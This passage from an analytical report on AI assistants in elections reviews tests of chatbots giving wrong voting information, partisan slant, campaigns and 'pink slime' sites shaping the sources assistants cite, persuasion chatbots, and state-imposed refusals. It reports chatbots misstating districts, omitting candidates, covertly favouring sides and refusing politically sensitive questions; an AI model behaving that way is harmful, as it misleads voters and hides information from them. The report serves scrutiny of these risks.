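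The measured slant towards each user's own party was tiny when ChatGPT used its memory of real users. It is therefore plausible that today's most popular assistant reinforces its users' existing political views, but the effect is probably weak. It would mostly cancel out in a vote count, unless one side's supporters became keener to vote than the other's. The slant could grow as assistants store more about their users, so this judgement may not hold for long.

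### Wrong facts about candidates and voting

The best-documented problem is missing or wrong voting information, rather than persuasion. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test of six popular chatbots in October 2026. Reporters asked for voter guides for addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of them. The chatbots failed to name the congressional district in 48% of the guides and named the wrong one in 22% of the rest, so about one guide in nine gave the wrong district.

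Among the larger errors, ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude listed two candidates for state office as running in Wyoming's US Senate race. Most guides carried a warning that they might contain errors, but it often appeared below a long, confident answer. After the *Post* contacted the companies, Amazon paused voter guides on Alexa, and OpenAI appeared to change how ChatGPT handled the request.

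Other tests produced very different error rates. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), the group Innovating for the Public Good reports on more than 150,000 AI answers about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error.

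By contrast, States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no factual errors in 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI search early in the year. A few months earlier, the error rates had been 8.2% and 6.9%.

| Test | What the chatbots had to answer | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| States United, January and February | Common voter questions, mostly in three states | 0% |
| Bloomberg Government, May | Questions about elections | Nearly 36% |
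| Gardner, October | How to vote | 13.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan, October | The district for an address, when the guide named one | 22% |

The choice of chatbot explains part of the range. In Gardner's data, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four, and ChatGPT to one in ten. States United tested neither Claude nor Copilot. The questions also matter, because matching an address to a district takes precise local data, while the date of a state's primary is on thousands of websites.

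An answer with no errors can also mislead by leaving out information. When States United asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers. An assistant that repeatedly omits minor candidates puts them at a disadvantage, whatever their politics.

By a rough calculation, misleading chatbot answers about how to vote have little effect on a national result. If 8% of one million adults use chatbots for election information, and 40% of those ask about registration, polling places or postal voting, as Pew found, that is 32,000 people. If each asks one question and 5.9% of the answers could mislead, about 1,900 people get a potentially harmful answer. If one in ten of them then fails to vote, 190 votes are lost. If those votes would have split 60–40 between the parties, the margin changes by 38 votes per million adults.

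The harm is uneven, however. In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, chatbots gave a refusal, an error or no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which models gave less accurate information to users with weaker English or less education.

There is strong evidence that assistants give voters wrong information. The claim that these mistakes decide elections is overstated, except perhaps in very small contests. A mistake still matters to anyone who loses their vote because of it, and companies can fix such mistakes by using official data, which wouldn't fix most slant.

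### Campaigns and governments shape the sources

An assistant that searches the web can pick up a slant its maker did not intend. Velez and colleagues cite a *New York Times* article from July 2026 on politicians' attempts to change what chatbots say about them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), campaigns have begun publishing more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation.

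Getting false information into a chatbot's answers may not take much effort. When the *Post* asked ChatGPT for a guide to a Georgia county, it gave a wrong district taken from a website labelled as largely AI-generated. The website's owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it.

Partisan groups run "pink slime" sites, which pose as independent local newspapers. In *Politico Magazine* in September 2026, two analysts at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, described an audit of how often chatbots cite these sites. According to Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), seven chatbots cited them in 48.2% of their responses, and the rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Only one of 168 responses mentioned that the source was partisan.

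Those percentages do not describe ordinary political questions. NewsGuard based its questions on stories that 12 of these sites had recently covered, so the sites were unusually relevant. It also counted any response that cited at least one partisan source. Gardner's group counted individual citations, and partisan outlets made up 8.3% of them even on questions that repeated political attacks. An answer with nine ordinary sources and one partisan source would score 100% by NewsGuard's method and 10% by Gardner's.

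The chatbots cited left-leaning pink slime sites three times as often as right-leaning ones. The analysts suggest this may be because the left-leaning sites publish much more. If so, a group can influence the chatbots' answers just by producing more text, which AI has made easy.

Official campaign websites made up 4.6% of all citations in Gardner's data, slightly less than social media's 6%. In October the chatbots cited campaign sites about two and a half times as often as social media, because their citations of social media had fallen sharply. Local and regional news outlets supplied 17% of all citations, so a campaign might gain more from favourable coverage in local news outlets, real or fake, than from rewriting its own website.

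The evidence that foreign governments could sway voters through AI assistants is indirect. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which models gave answers more favourable to the regime when prompted in the languages of countries with less press freedom. State media may have supplied much of the training text in those languages. If so, a government could influence a model it does not own, but the research doesn't show that this influence changes the views of voters in another country.

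Outsiders are certainly shaping some of AI assistants' answers. None of these audits measured whether readers changed their opinions or votes, so the size of the effect is unknown. Velez and colleagues did not slant their assistant's sources on basic income, but they think slanted sources could have had a larger effect than the one they found. The risk is probably greatest in local contests, where a single website may be one of the few sources on a candidate.

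### Campaigns run their own persuasive chatbots

Since chatbots now beat professional canvassers in typed conversations, a campaign could in theory replace thousands of volunteers with software, but it would have difficulty finding people who want to talk with it. The rate calculated earlier from Chen and colleagues' adverts was one person persuaded for every 870 who saw them. At that rate, a campaign would have to show an advert to 8.7 million people to persuade 10,000, or to about 26 million if only a third of the effect lasted until polling day.

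Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading a voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, but that price can apply only to the first, most willing listeners. Simon and Altay note that spending on online adverts with Google and Meta came to $1.35 billion during the 2024 US presidential election. At Chen and colleagues' price, that sum would persuade 18 to 28 million voters, which is implausible.

A campaign's supporters are more willing than its opponents to talk to its chatbot. Chatbots have persuaded sympathisers to sign petitions and made voters slightly more inclined to turn out for a candidate they already liked. Campaigns are therefore more likely to gain from using chatbots to mobilise supporters than from using them to convert opponents. The fear that campaign chatbots will convert voters on a mass scale is overstated (moderate confidence). It would become more realistic if campaigns could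 place persuasive agents in conversations people were already having, for example on messaging apps.

### One provider, or a state behind it, dominates

Nearly all the reassuring evidence comes from places where voters hear competing messages. Kalla and Broockman attribute the tiny effects of late campaign contact partly to how much other information voters already have. Simon and Altay limit their argument to broadly democratic countries. Neither conclusion applies where one government controls the main assistant, the search engine and the press.

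Some state influence on models is already visible. Metaxa and Engler report that Chinese models such as DeepSeek refuse to answer about a third of questions on topics that are politically sensitive in China. These refusals can keep people from learning that a dispute exists, even though they don't directly persuade anyone. A user who asks about a banned protest and gets no answer may not know what else to search for.

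In a country that already censors its press, an assistant with the same restrictions may change opinion little, because it replaces sources that said the same things. It would change opinion more where people lost access to a foreign assistant or open search engine they had been using. A democratic government could also gain influence by pressing a dominant company to alter its assistant's answers, and users might never learn of the request.

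About nine in ten chatbot users in the United States had used ChatGPT by early 2026, but they still had television, websites, friends and rival assistants. This is a reason to think one provider's slant would have limited effects there at present. Where people lack these alternatives, large effects are plausible, but no experiment offers a sound estimate of their size. Confidence is high that states can control what an assistant says, but low about how far this changes beliefs.

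### Harms that do not depend on votes

Simon's 2026 article distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement through deception. A covertly slanted assistant falls between the two. Each argument may be true and open to inspection, but the user doesn't know that someone chose it to favour one side. People can reasonably object to this secrecy even if it doesn't change their minds, just as they could object to a doctor who prescribed the right medicine while secretly taking payments from a drug company.

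Heavy reliance on an AI assistant raises a different concern, even if the assistant is unbiased. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) use the term "belief offloading" for people letting an AI system form and maintain their beliefs for them, in ways that affect how they act and what else they believe. A voter who does this may be unable to explain or defend their choice, and many voters who rely on the same system may come to share its mistakes.

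People who ask an AI for help with voting don't always give up their own judgement. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes Robert Siebelink, a Californian who faced 61 candidates for governor and asked Claude to suggest those closest to his values. He gave up some of his own judgement if he would otherwise have studied all 61, but Claude may have helped him use it if he would otherwise have picked a familiar name. Other people who had used AI to research their choices said it let them vote with more confidence, though they could have felt confident even if the advice was slanted.

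Trust in democracy can also fall even if no votes change. In the article on the real problem for democracy, Simon warns that institutions could become more fragile if people believe that politicians use AI to meddle in elections. Simon and Altay add that alarmist predictions may reduce trust in democracy and draw attention from older threats, such as voter disenfranchisement and the intimidation of election officials. Exaggerated claims about companies choosing presidents can therefore do harm. Dismissing every complaint about slant can also do harm, because people who later find a real case will have less reason to believe the next denial.

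Control over an assistant is a form of power even when nobody abuses it. Metaxa and Engler argue that companies already make political choices when they decide which questions to refuse, which sources to display and how to balance neutrality against accuracy. Most users can't see these choices, and voters can't remove the people who make them. A newspaper owner has similar freedom, but every reader of the paper gets the same edition and can keep a copy. An assistant's owner can change millions of private answers overnight, and the public can't tell what changed unless someone has saved the old ones.
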